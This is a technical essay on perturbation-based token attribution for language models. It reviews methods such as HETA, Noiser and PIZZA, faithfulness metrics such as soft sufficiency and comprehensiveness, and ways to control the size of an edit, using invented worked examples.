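In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) illustrate saturation with a function that returns x₁ + x₂ − 2 when this is positive and zero otherwise. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the output and gradient are both zero, but raising x₁ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. They conclude that attribution needs second derivatives as well as gradients.

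The example doesn't support that conclusion, because the function is flat around the starting point and its second derivatives there are zero too. Noise can reveal the slope if it is large enough. With a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, about 8 per cent of random draws push the sum above 2 and produce a positive output. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically none do. Second derivatives are useful at the top of a curve, where the gradient is zero but the output falls in every direction.

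HETA's curvature term also differs from the average drop under noise. It multiplies the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s and adds up the absolute values. If the output curves upwards by 3 in one coordinate and downwards by 3 in another, the Hessian's trace is zero and the average drop is about zero, but HETA's term is 3 + 3 = 6. The term therefore includes sensitivity that cancels in a signed average, but it can't show whether the noise would raise or lower the output.

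The full score for token i combines this curvature Sᵢ with two other quantities:

score = Mᵢ × (0.5 × Sᵢ + 0.5 × Iᵢ)

Iᵢ is the KL divergence caused by masking the token, and Mᵢ is a weight based on how attention carries information from the token to the prediction. Because HETA masks tokens, part of its score has the same problems as token removal. HETA performed worse when Pramanik and colleagues left out any of the three components, so the curvature term seems to add something. They also checked how stable the attributions were by adding noise to the embeddings and recomputing the scores several times. HETA's scores varied less than those of the methods they compared it with.

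Another of their tests is hard to interpret. Each of 2,000 passages joined part of a story to a science text that answered a question, and the score was the share of attribution on science tokens minus the share on story tokens. If the shares in a passage add up to one, as Pramanik and colleagues state, the score cannot exceed 1, but they report between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. The published scores must be on a different scale, and the size of HETA's lead is unclear without knowing which.

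*GrAInS* (2025) describes SmoothGrad, an older method that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the gradients, which reduces the effect of the function's irregularities at any single point. If the input lies in a flat region and the noise is large enough, some of the noisy copies will fall outside that region, where the gradient is not zero. Each copy needs its own backward pass, so SmoothGrad is slower than computing a single gradient.

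### A vector that matches no word

The main objection to noise is that the altered vector usually doesn't belong to any token, and during ordinary training a model receives only the vectors in its embedding table. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to zero vectors and padding tokens, which models that predict the next token have never learned to treat as missing information. This objection applies to the test of Jacobian Scopes, which used zero vectors, and also to Liu and colleagues' repeat of the test with padding tokens, in which a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations.

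Random noise almost never moves the embedding of "doctor" close to that of a neighbour such as "physician", because embeddings have thousands of dimensions. Suppose that embeddings have 2,500 coordinates, that "physician" lies at a distance of 1 from "doctor", and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. The noise vector is then about 5 units long, five times the distance between the two words. But to end up closer to "physician", the embedding would have to move more than 0.5 towards it, which is five standard deviations and happens about once in 3.5 million draws. The noisy embedding is therefore almost always far from both words but still closer to "doctor". Adding noise thus tests something different from swapping a word for a near neighbour, though both may look like small changes in embedding space.

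Equal noise doesn't necessarily change meaning equally, either. Many current models rescale each vector to a standard length before their first layer processes it. If two embeddings have lengths of 1 and 4, noise with a length of 1 therefore distorts the shorter one much more. The distance between neighbouring embeddings may also matter. A small shift might make "seven" hard to distinguish from "eight" but leave a token with no close neighbours recognisable, although none of the experiments described here measured this.

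One correction is to make the noise proportional to the embedding. If each coordinate's noise has a standard deviation of s times the size of that coordinate, the root-mean-square change is s times the length of the vector obtained by multiplying the gradient and the embedding coordinate by coordinate. That length is the score in an older method, Input×Gradient, at least in the form that Liu and colleagues used as a baseline, so their results allow an indirect comparison of the two kinds of noise. Semantic Scope, which corresponds to equal noise for all tokens, did better in six of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and Input×Gradient in the other six. Proportional noise was better for both Qwen models and equal noise for both Llama models, so neither is clearly better for models in general.

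Large departures from real embeddings seem to distort attributions. When integrated gradients uses an all-zero reference input, most of its path consists of vectors that match no word. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along this path for one sentence. Near the all-zero end, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens, which models tend to attend heavily to whatever they contain. Halfway along, words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The informative word, "Columbia", stood out only near the real input. Small amounts of noise should cause less distortion, but they reveal little that a gradient wouldn't. The flat-region example needs a large step, and the model's response is hardest to interpret when steps are large.

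## Testing whether the resulting scores are faithful

A language model doesn't record how much each token mattered, so attribution scores can't be checked against a correct answer. Most tests use the scores to decide how to change the prompt again, then measure the output. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should change the output a lot, and keeping only those tokens should preserve most of it.

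### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung and colleagues turned these expectations into two metrics in 2020. Let x be the prompt, y the original output and R the set of top-scoring tokens, for example the top 30 per cent:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | R alone)

Faithful scores should give high comprehensiveness and sufficiency near zero. As an invented example, suppose a model assigns "basketball" a probability of 0.70 as the completion of "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", and the top tokens are "LeBron", "James" and "sport". If the probability is 0.10 without those tokens and 0.65 with only those tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05.

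These metrics treat all tokens in R alike, whether a token scores 0.9 or 0.5. They also rely on prompts such as "professionally plays the of", so they have the same problem with unfamiliar inputs.

Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions in 2023 to deal with both problems. These need scores between 0 and 1. For a token with score s, the test keeps each number in the token's embedding with probability s and sets it to zero otherwise. If embeddings have 2,500 numbers, a token that scores 0.8 keeps about 2,000 of them. A second altered prompt keeps each number with probability 1 − s, so it mostly erases the high-scoring tokens.

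The test then measures how far each altered prompt moves the model's probabilities for the next token. It uses the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions p and q over the vocabulary is

H(p, q) = √[ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ] / √2

Write D_keep and D_remove for the distances that the two altered prompts cause, and D₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero. The metrics are

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

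Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

NS stands for normalised sufficiency and NC for normalised comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both. Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of only two words:

| Input | "basketball" | "football" | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| High-scoring tokens mostly kept | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| High-scoring tokens mostly erased | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.255 |
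| All embeddings zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.325 |

Soft-NS is (0.325 − 0.100) / 0.325, or 0.69, and Soft-NC is 0.255 / 0.325, or 0.79.

The soft metrics use the whole range of scores, but the altered inputs are still unnatural. An embedding with a fifth of its values set to zero matches no word, and neither does one with added noise.

### Tests that resemble the method

A test that deletes tokens may favour methods that delete tokens, because their scores already measure the effect of deletion. Pham and colleagues found that marginalisation and deletion each did better when the test changed the text the same way the method did. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that rankings of attribution methods can also depend on the kind of removal.

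This advantage does not always appear, though. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed tokens from film reviews one by one, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger gap is better. On the long reviews in IMDb, leave-one-out had a gap of 3.14, while the best method, which traces the output back through the model's layers, had 6.75. A likely reason is that long reviews repeat their opinions. Leave-one-out gives low scores to words that express the same opinion, because removing one leaves the others in place, but the test removes many of them together.

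Tests of this kind are still standard. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution for models that read images and text as faithful if removing the top-ranked tokens makes the response's likelihood fall quickly. Its method, VTRACE, masks the whole image and the whole text to set the total attribution each gets. The main test removes image and text tokens in order of their scores, so it is similar to the measurement used to divide attribution between image and text.

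A second test avoids much of this problem because it ranks only the parts of the image. The masking step multiplies all the image scores by the same number, so it can't change their order. VTRACE still did best on MMStar, one of six sets of visual questions, and the masking step can't explain that lead. When the test removed the top-ranked image parts first, the area under the likelihood curve was 0.352 for VTRACE and 0.384 for the next best method (lower is better).

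### Leave-one-out as a reference

Some researchers judge other methods against leave-one-out. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) notes that work on attributing answers to a context often sets out to approximate leave-one-out with less computation. You et al. choose it because it depends only on the model's outputs, not on how the computation is implemented.

They illustrate this with the product of 2, 3 and 4. A program can multiply 2 by 3 first or 3 by 4 first, and the result is 24 either way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the steps of a computation and, in the version they examine, splits it equally between the two factors at each multiplication. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one number to zero lowers the result by 24 in both programs, so leave-one-out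 gives each number 24.

You and colleagues then compared two versions of LRP with leave-one-out on BERT classifiers. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, the scores from AttnLRP had an average correlation of 0.22 with leave-one-out. The correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, which doesn't pass any of the output back through the attention weights. But AttnLRP did slightly better when they removed tokens in order of score, with a gap of 0.83 against 0.79 for CP-LRP. A method can therefore agree more closely with leave-one-out and still do worse on a removal test.

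The argument from the product is a good reason to prefer leave-one-out to LRP as a reference, but not to prefer it to other perturbation methods. Scores from swapping in a synonym or adding noise also don't depend on how the computation is arranged. Leave-one-out is preferable to those methods mainly because it needs no choice of replacement, and the case for it is strongest when the question is what removing a token does.

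For single words, agreement with leave-one-out shows only that a method approximates the effect of removing a word, including any effect of the damage this does to the text. You et al. removed tokens by blocking attention to them, and acknowledge that this may give the model unfamiliar inputs.

### Noiser against nine other methods

The evaluation of Noiser, which adds a limited amount of noise to embeddings, shows how much results depend on the choice of test. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared Noiser with nine other methods using the two soft metrics. They divided each metric by its value for random scores, took the logarithm and added the results, so a combined score of zero is no better than random.

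They used three kinds of prompt. Known has short factual prompts like the one about LeBron James. LongRA has related words with an irrelevant sentence between them, such as "Japan" and "capital", which should lead to "Tokyo". WikiBio has the openings of Wikipedia articles, which the models continue for ten tokens. These are the averages for six models, with each total split into its two parts:

| Prompts | Noiser, total | Occlusion, total | Noiser, Soft-NS | Occlusion, Soft-NS | Noiser, Soft-NC | Occlusion, Soft-NC |
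|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1.81 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
| LongRA | 5.07 | 3.01 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 4.47 | 2.49 |
| WikiBio | 5.58 | 3.67 | 1.64 | 1.21 | 3.94 | 2.46 |

Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and measures how the output changes, came second on LongRA and WikiBio. Input×Gradient came second on Known, with a score of 0.59.

Most of Noiser's lead comes from Soft-NC. On the Known dataset, occlusion scored higher than Noiser on Soft-NS for five of the six models. Noiser therefore seems better at finding tokens whose erasure changes the output, but hardly better at finding tokens that are enough to preserve it.

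The logarithms can also make small differences look large. For Qwen2-0.5B on WikiBio, the Soft-NS part of Noiser's score was 4.30. Soft-NS can't exceed 1, so if the logarithms are natural, the Soft-NS for random scores was at most about 0.014. A Soft-NS of 0.05 for Noiser and 0.0007 for random scores would also give about 4.3, although both would preserve almost none of the output.

The LongRA results in the April 2025 version of the paper appear to contain an error. Eight of the nine other methods have identical values, to four decimal places, for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The two models differ in size, and their scores cover only the prompts each answered correctly (209 and 148, respectively), so the match can't be a coincidence. Someone probably copied one model's results into the other's column. Without the Gemma models, Noiser averages 4.99 on LongRA and occlusion averages 2.79, so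 the error doesn't explain Noiser's lead.

A bigger concern is that Noiser resembles the metrics used to test it. Noiser changes numbers in a token's embedding and leaves the rest of the prompt in place, and the soft metrics do much the same by setting some of the numbers to zero. If the model's output is easily disrupted by changes to a token's embedding, that token could score highly in both, whether or not its meaning mattered. No experiment has measured how much this helps Noiser, so the advantage is a hypothesis.

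### Letting a judge guess the output

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also introduced a test that doesn't alter the embeddings. They gave the top-scoring half of a prompt's words to another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, and asked it to guess the missing completion. The answerability rate is the share of prompts for which Llama guesses correctly. The answerability score also takes into account how much of the attribution fell on the words Llama received.

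On the Known prompts, occlusion had a higher answerability rate than Noiser, 51 per cent against 45 when the judge had one guess and 63 against 60 when it had five. Occlusion also needed the fewest words before the judge could guess correctly. Noiser had the higher answerability score, 0.438 against 0.356. The paper concludes that Noiser consistently beats the other methods on the answerability rate, but in its results Noiser beat occlusion for only one of the six models when the judge had one guess, and only one when it had five.

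Noiser's higher answerability score is weak evidence in its favour, because the score depends on more than which words a method chooses. If two methods choose the same half of the words, the judge guesses equally well, but the method that concentrates more of its attribution on those words scores higher. The score's scale is also unclear. For Llama3-8B, Noiser scored 0.486 although its rate was only 41 per cent. This would be impossible if the score counted positive shares of a total of one, so either some of Noiser's token scores were negative or they were on another scale.

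A correct guess also depends on what the judge knows. A judge given "LeBron" and "sport" will probably answer "basketball" even if the model under study relied on other words. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues rightly call answerability a measure of plausibility, because it can show that the chosen words are enough for a well-informed reader to answer correctly, but not that the model used them.

### How much text a soft metric keeps

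The soft metrics have a flaw. In the extreme case where a method gives every token a score of 1, one altered prompt keeps every token and the other erases them all. Soft-NS and Soft-NC are then both 1, even though the scores don't distinguish between tokens.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a milder form of this problem in practice. A method with higher average scores keeps more of the prompt when the test measures sufficiency and erases more when it measures comprehensiveness. This tends to raise both metrics, even if the method ranks tokens no better. In their tests, which erase all or none of a token's embedding, random scores kept about 80 words of a film review on average, while the value zeroing method kept 8.

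Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share π of the prompt. It raises each of the m token scores to a power α and chooses α so that

(s₁^α + s₂^α + … + s_m^α) / m = π

With scores of 0.64 and 0.04 and a target of 0.5, α is 0.5 and the new scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

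The correction changed the rankings considerably. The table covers IMDb film reviews, and all ranks are out of eight methods. The original Soft-NS results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the corrected ranks are for that model and Mistral-7B, in no particular order. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept | Original Soft-NS | Original rank | Corrected ranks |
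|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1 | 3 and 5 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2 | 8 and 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3 | 4 and 7 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 | 7 | 1 and 2 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8 | 2 and 1 |

Random scores fell from second place to last, as they should in a sound test. The correction worked less well for Soft-NC. On SST-2, the set of short film-review sentences, random scores ranked first of nine methods on corrected Soft-NC for one model and second for the other. Soft-NC rises with any large change in the output, even one caused by an odd input, and controlling the amount of text doesn't prevent that.

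The power α doesn't fully remove the effect of scale either. Halving a method's scores from 0.64 and 0.04 to 0.32 and 0.02 changes the corrected scores from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.70 and 0.30. The test then treats the tokens as more alike, although the ratio between their uncorrected scores hasn't changed. Rescaling every method's scores to the same range first would avoid this.

Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM had the best corrected Soft-NC for both models, but its lead for one of them was only 0.520 to 0.517. A lead this small could be due to how Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses. For each dataset and model, they picked the number that did best on the corrected metrics. ReAGent did poorly, but they limited it to 32 rounds of replacement to save time, while Zhao and Shan's runs had needed more than 100 on average.

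Noiser's results predate the correction, and its lead may partly reflect the scale of its scores. According to the instructions for their published code, Ghasemi Madani and colleagues set the option for normalising scores only for Noiser. If this changed how much of the prompt was kept when Noiser was tested, the comparison was uneven. Running all ten methods with the same normalisation and the same π would show whether the scale of the scores contributed to Noiser's lead.

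### Planting a known cause

An experimenter can get closer to a correct answer by building a prompt in which she knows what the output depends on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a short message with an invented password in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for the password. Nothing else in the text contained it. They then calculated

hit ratio = (scores of the instructions, hidden message and question) / (sum of all scores)

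One study tested seven attribution methods, including TokenSHAP, AT2 and several gradient and attention methods, mainly on Llama-2-7B, an older model. Even in the shortest prompts, more than half of the attribution went to irrelevant text, and in prompts of 10,000 tokens the share was over 90 per cent. Much of this misplaced attribution went to words such as "the" and "of" and to the ends of sentences.

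The hit ratio falls with length partly because the small scores of irrelevant tokens add up. Suppose that 50 relevant tokens score 1 each and every irrelevant token scores 0.05. With 500 irrelevant tokens the hit ratio is 67 per cent, and with 4,000 it is 20 per cent, although every relevant token still scores twenty times as high as any irrelevant one. Someone who looks only at the top ten tokens would see no error in either case, so reporting the ranking of the tokens alongside the hit ratio would be useful.

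The test also assumes that irrelevant text has no effect on the output. The password certainly came from the hidden message, but a long digression could still lower the probability the model assigns to the password, and a faithful method should then give the digression a nonzero score. Deleting or replacing the digression and measuring that probability again would show whether it had this effect.

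Zhang and colleagues also used prompts with three conflicting passwords, and the model consistently assigned the highest probability to the first. This could make a harder test, because all three messages look relevant and a method has to identify the one the model used. When they increased the model's attention to the second message, the probability of its password rose from about 14 to 40 per cent and overtook that of the first. Their attribution method, Attention Bias Optimization, builds on this result by searching for the smallest changes in attention that make an output more likely. They report that it beat existing methods by 10 to 30 per cent on the hidden-message tests. Those tests don't alter attention, so the method's lead can't come from being tested with the same perturbation it uses.

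LongRA allows a similar check because each prompt contains a known distraction. In its prompts about countries and capitals, Noiser gave more attribution to the country and the word "capital" than the best competing methods did, and little to the irrelevant sentence. This is better evidence for Noiser than its results on the soft metrics, because the experimenters knew which words mattered before computing any scores. But LongRA covers only one simple kind of prompt, and copying a password or recalling a capital is much easier to trace than long reasoning.

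### Retraining and prediction

Pham and colleagues compared leave-one-out with marginalisation by retraining a model without the top-scoring words, which answers the objection that the model has never seen text with words missing. The test shows which words are useful for the task, but the new model may use them differently from the original. It can also miss important words that have substitutes. If every negative review contains both "dull" and "boring", a model retrained without "dull" can learn the label from "boring", even if the original relied on "dull". Retraining a large language model for each attribution method would also be far too expensive, and the result wouldn't explain any single response.

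A more practical test is to set aside some altered prompts, compute the scores from the others, and check how well those scores predict the changes in the model's output on the prompts set aside. The simplest way to predict the effect of removing several tokens is to add their scores.

In the story about the doctor and his patient, the leave-one-out scores predict the effect of removing one noun exactly, but only a tenth of the effect of removing both. The Shapley values predict the effect of removing both exactly, but overstate the effect of removing one by a factor of ten. A test with only one kind of removal would therefore make one of the methods look perfect. Testing both kinds would show that no set of scores with one number per word fits this prompt.

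If all the altered prompts come from deletion, accurate predictions show only that the scores describe deletion well. A harder test would use scores computed from deletion to predict which words matter most when the experimenter substitutes synonyms or rewrites the prompt. A failure would need careful interpretation, because deleting "doctor" and replacing it with "physician" test different things, so the correct rankings may differ. Scores based on synonyms or noise might predict new kinds of change better than deletion scores do, but this is still a hypothesis. Someone who wants to improve a prompt's wording should reserve rewordings for this test, since those are the changes she plans to make.

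## What several perturbations together can show about a token

Each kind of perturbation leaves a different part of the prompt intact, so the same word can score high under one and low under another. These differences could help show which property of the word affected the output, but measuring them takes more model runs. The table gives the number of runs for a prompt of 100 tokens in five sentences. It assumes 33 likely replacements, three synonyms and ten noise vectors of fixed strength for each token, ten paraphrases of each sentence, and one run of the unaltered prompt.

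| Perturbation | Keeps | Changes | Access needed | Runs with log-probabilities | Runs with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The other words and their order | The word's meaning and form, often the grammar | Any API | 101 | 4,040 |
| Likely replacements | Usually the grammar | The word and often its meaning | An API and a model that proposes words | 3,301 | 132,040 |
| Synonym swap | The grammar and roughly the meaning | Spelling, frequency and associations | An API and a source of synonyms | 301 | 12,040 |
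| Paraphrase | The meaning of the sentence | Several words and often their order | An API and a model that rewrites | 51 | 2,040 |
| Embedding noise | All other tokens and the prompt's length | The numbers that represent the token | The model's weights | 1,001 | Not possible |

The text-only figures assume 40 responses to each prompt, the default in Rauba and colleagues' published code. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a cheaper option for closed models, recording only whether the most likely output changes, but this makes the scores rougher.

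Deletion, synonyms and paraphrases together take 451 runs with log-probabilities, since they share the run of the unaltered prompt. An experimenter could avoid most of these runs by deleting every word first and trying the other changes only on words with high scores. But she would then skip any word whose information is repeated elsewhere in the context.

### Four patterns and their rival explanations

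Suppose a model receives the prompt "Summarise this memo for the board. Sales rose in March, up 4 per cent, after the firm gave customers a discount." The invented scores below measure how much each edit changes the meaning of the model's summary, beyond the variation between repeated runs.

| Word | Deletion | Synonym | Paraphrase of its sentence | Fluent word with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
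| discount | 2.1 | 0.1 (reduction) | 0.2 | 1.9 (refund) |
| Summarise | 1.8 | 1.6 (Condense) | 1.5 | 4.0 (Translate) |
| gave | 1.5 | 0.1 (offered) | 0.2 | 0.2 (promised) |
| rose | 0.2 | 0.1 (increased) | 0.2 | 2.4 (fell) |

The scores for "discount" suggest that the model relied on the word's meaning. If so, replacing it with "price cut" should also change the summary very little. If "price cut" scores as high as "refund", this explanation is wrong. The gap between the synonym and deletion scores could also appear for a word whose meaning the model ignored, because substituting a synonym is a smaller edit than deleting the word. The high score for "refund" counts against this alternative, because the sentence with "refund" is just as fluent as the original.

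"Summarise" has high scores for both the synonym and the paraphrases, which suggests that the model relied on the wording. If so, putting the word back into a reworded sentence, such as "For the board, summarise the memo below", should bring back most of the original summary. But the rewordings may have changed the request, since "Condense" could call for a shorter text. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, warn that it is hard to change syntax without affecting meaning. In one of their examples, replacing "their friends" with "them" loses the information about who the students saw. If only the doubtful rewordings of "Summarise" change the summary, the model probably responded to a different request. Rewording the memo as well would test whether the model reacts to any rewording, in which case it has no special dependence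 on "Summarise".

Deleting "gave" leaves "after the firm customers a discount". Since the fluent replacements "offered" and "promised" both score low, the high deletion score probably comes from the damaged grammar. If so, a fluent version without the verb, such as "after the firm's customer discount", should also score low. Alternatively, the model may have used a meaning that all three verbs share, that the firm was willing to grant a discount. Replacing "gave" with "refused" would test this. If the summary changes a great deal, the verb's meaning mattered, though the damaged grammar may also have raised the deletion score.

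Deleting "rose" gives a low score, while replacing it with the contradictory word "fell" gives a high one. The likely reason is that "up" supplies the same information as "rose", a redundancy that also makes leave-one-out scores misleading. If so, neutralising both words, as in "Sales changed in March, by 4 per cent", should have a much larger effect than neutralising either one alone. If it has little effect, the high score for "fell" probably came from what that word added to the prompt. "Sales fell in March, up 4 per cent" contradicts itself, and a model could react to the contradiction without having used "rose" in the original sentence.

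A model's memory can also lower the deletion score of a well-known fact in the prompt. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal values, to judge whether answers came from memory or from the supplied text. When either source alone could have provided the answer, the probe attributed 87.1 per cent of the answers to the text. A low deletion score therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the fact in the prompt.

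All four interpretations are hypotheses. Testing them would require prompts for which the experimenter already knows whether the output depends on a word's meaning, its form or neither.

### Controlling the size of the edit

The invented scores are not on a common scale across columns. Deleting "discount" scores 2.1 and replacing it with "reduction" scores 0.1, but part of that gap may arise because deletion is a bigger change.

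*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) measured how the size of an edit affects a model's answers. GPT-5.2 paraphrased 100 descriptions of patients, changing between 5 and 60 per cent of the tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B answered yes-or-no questions about each patient. The lightest paraphrases changed 6 per cent of the answers on whether the patient could manage at home, and the heaviest changed 14 per cent. Altering twelve times as many tokens therefore changed only a little over twice as many answers. Dividing a score by the number of altered tokens would overcorrect for the size of the edit, so it is safer to compare edits of the same size.

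As a baseline for each edit, Yang and colleagues generated a paraphrase that changed about the same share of the tokens. They used these baselines to re-examine an earlier study that had found models sensitive to a patient's gender and to the style of the text. The edits swapped the gender, removed all signs of it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added expressive language. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases, and all 5 involved expressive language and the smaller of two models. Compared with repeated runs of the unaltered prompt, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of the 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline.

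This study comes close to the combined design, because it applies removal, replacement, changes of style and paraphrasing to the same prompts. Where it found no effect of gender, it may have missed one, because the sample was small, the threshold for significance was strict, and any paraphrase that accidentally changed the meaning raised the baseline. Still, the method can detect strong effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers. The method also found a small gender bias in a larger set of professional biographies, where changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5.

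Single-token attribution needs a different version of this control. A paraphrase that changes 1 per cent of a 100-token prompt changes only one token, so it is a synonym swap elsewhere in the prompt. The experimenter also needs many matched edits of the same prompt, because she can't average over 100 patients.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, used a nearby span of the same width as a control for each keyword they perturbed. With several such controls, we can check whether a score is unusual for its kind of edit. To use invented baselines, if deleting other verbs from similar sentences gives an average score of 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 1.5 for "gave" is ordinary. If deleting other nouns averages 0.6 with the same standard deviation, the 2.1 for "discount" is five standard deviations above average. Comparing each score with controls for the same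 kind of edit puts deletion and synonym scores on a common scale without assuming that the two edits are equally large. This takes many extra runs, and controls that happen to include important words will make the baseline too high.

Another approach is to match edits by semantic distance. Amara and colleagues describe making small changes with replacements whose embeddings are within a maximum distance of the original word's, and large changes with replacements beyond a minimum distance. They acknowledge that the limits are subjective and that it is unclear which embeddings best capture meaning. The method could also treat replacing "rose" with its antonym "fell" as a small change. Deletion leaves no replacement word, so the experimenter would have to compare vectors for the whole sentence.

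Matching perturbations by likelihood controls how odd the altered prompt is. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, divided the perplexity of each altered prompt by that of the original. This ratio barely changes when one word is damaged in a long text. An edit that makes a single token 1,000 times less probable doubles the perplexity of a 10-token prompt but raises that of a 100-token prompt by only 7 per cent. The total change in log-probability avoids this problem. But matching by likelihood does little to control how much the meaning changes, because "Sales fell in March" is about as probable as "Sales rose in March".

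Zheng and colleagues also seem to have applied their ratio in the wrong direction. They present it as a filter for plausible text, but they kept the fifth of the altered prompts with the highest ratios, which are the least natural ones.

Of these methods, random edits of equal size seem the best default for attribution, because they show directly how the model reacts to that kind of edit. Semantic distance and likelihood can help select the random edits. A simpler precaution is to keep all edits small. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) perturbs single tokens to detect ambiguous questions, because rewriting a whole sentence could remove the ambiguity.

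Several other studies apply different perturbations to the same texts without matching the size of the perturbations. Tran tested models on the same 1,172 questions with four kinds of change. Realistic typing errors lowered accuracy by 2.30 points on average, repeated letters by 1.88, easily confused words by 0.85 and extra spaces by 0.34. We can't tell from these figures whether typing errors are more harmful in themselves or just altered more of the text. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) perturbed source articles with synonyms, paraphrases, and a mixture of typing errors and deletions, so its results don't show the effect of deletion alone.

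Zheng and colleagues applied five kinds of change to each part of a prompt, from inserting stray symbols to deleting the whole part. Changes of meaning did more harm than changes of form. The main instruction and the background information were the most vulnerable, while instructions about the format of the answer were relatively robust. The format instructions may have appeared robust partly because of how harm was measured. In the question-answering tests, an edit counted as harmful only if the correct answer no longer appeared in the output, so an edit that turned a one-word answer into a paragraph containing the same answer would not count.

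### The PIZZA example

In one example, an instruction about format had a high attribution score. *PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) introduced an open-source library from Leap Laboratories that computes attribution scores for closed models. Leap gave GPT-3.5 a short test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say what he thinks is in the box. The prompt ends with the format instruction, "Answer in 1 word". John has seen only the label, so the expected answer is "pencils", but GPT-3.5 got it wrong.

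PIZZA gave "word" a score of 0.31 and "1" a score of 0.27, while each of the three tokens in "pencils" scored 0.09. Leap concluded that the instruction mattered more than the actual contents of the box. The instruction did matter more than the label, "pencils", but the box actually contains an apple, and "apple" had the highest score, 0.36. Comparing whole phrases doesn't settle which mattered more. The tokens of "Answer in 1 word" add up to 0.98 and those of "an apple" to 0.51, but their averages are almost equal, at 0.245 and 0.255.

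The label's low score may come from perturbing larger chunks of text that contain it. Nine tokens in a row, from "box" before the label to "John" after it, have exactly the same score. This suggests that Leap used PIZZA's hierarchical method, which perturbs large overlapping chunks and splits only those with a high enough score. If so, PIZZA never tested "pencils" by itself. The method can take far fewer runs than one per token when only a few tokens matter, but four times as many or more when all of them do. It can also discard a chunk whose information appears elsewhere. The token boundaries add some uncertainty, because PIZZA used GPT-2's tokenizer in place of GPT-3.5's.

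GPT-3.5 gave a better answer when Leap changed the instruction. This suggests that the instruction matters, although a model that samples its tokens might have improved by chance. "Answer in 1 word" could affect only the format or it could affect the reasoning, and this result doesn't show which. If it affects only the format, the model without it might write "John thinks there is an apple in the box". The belief attributed to John would be the same, but the original one-word response would be much less probable. The instruction could affect the reasoning because a model that must answer at once has no tokens in which to work out what John knows.

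To separate these effects, the experimenter can vary the room for reasoning and the format of the final answer independently. She should count how often the answer is "pencils" instead of measuring how much the text changes. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Instruction | Room to reason first | Format of the answer | Correct answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in 1 word. | No | Word | 20 |
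| Answer in a sentence that starts with the object. | No | Sentence | 24 |
| Think it through, then answer in 1 word. | Yes | Word | 85 |
| Think it through, then answer in a sentence that starts with the object. | Yes | Sentence | 88 |

In these results, giving the model room to reason adds 64.5 correct answers on average and letting it answer in a sentence adds 3.5, so the instruction's effect is on reasoning. If both sentence versions did well and both one-word versions did badly, the answer format would be causing the mistake. If all four versions did about equally well, the instruction would affect only the form of the response, and its high attribution score would not explain why the model got John's belief wrong.

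"Think it through" also produces a longer response, which could help for some reason other than reasoning about John. To check this, the experimenter could ask for a sentence about the weather followed by a one-word answer. If that also produced about 85 correct answers, reasoning about John would not be the explanation. She should also try a synonym swap such as "Reply with 1 word", which keeps the one-word format and still leaves no room to reason. A large change in the number of correct answers would suggest that the wording itself matters.

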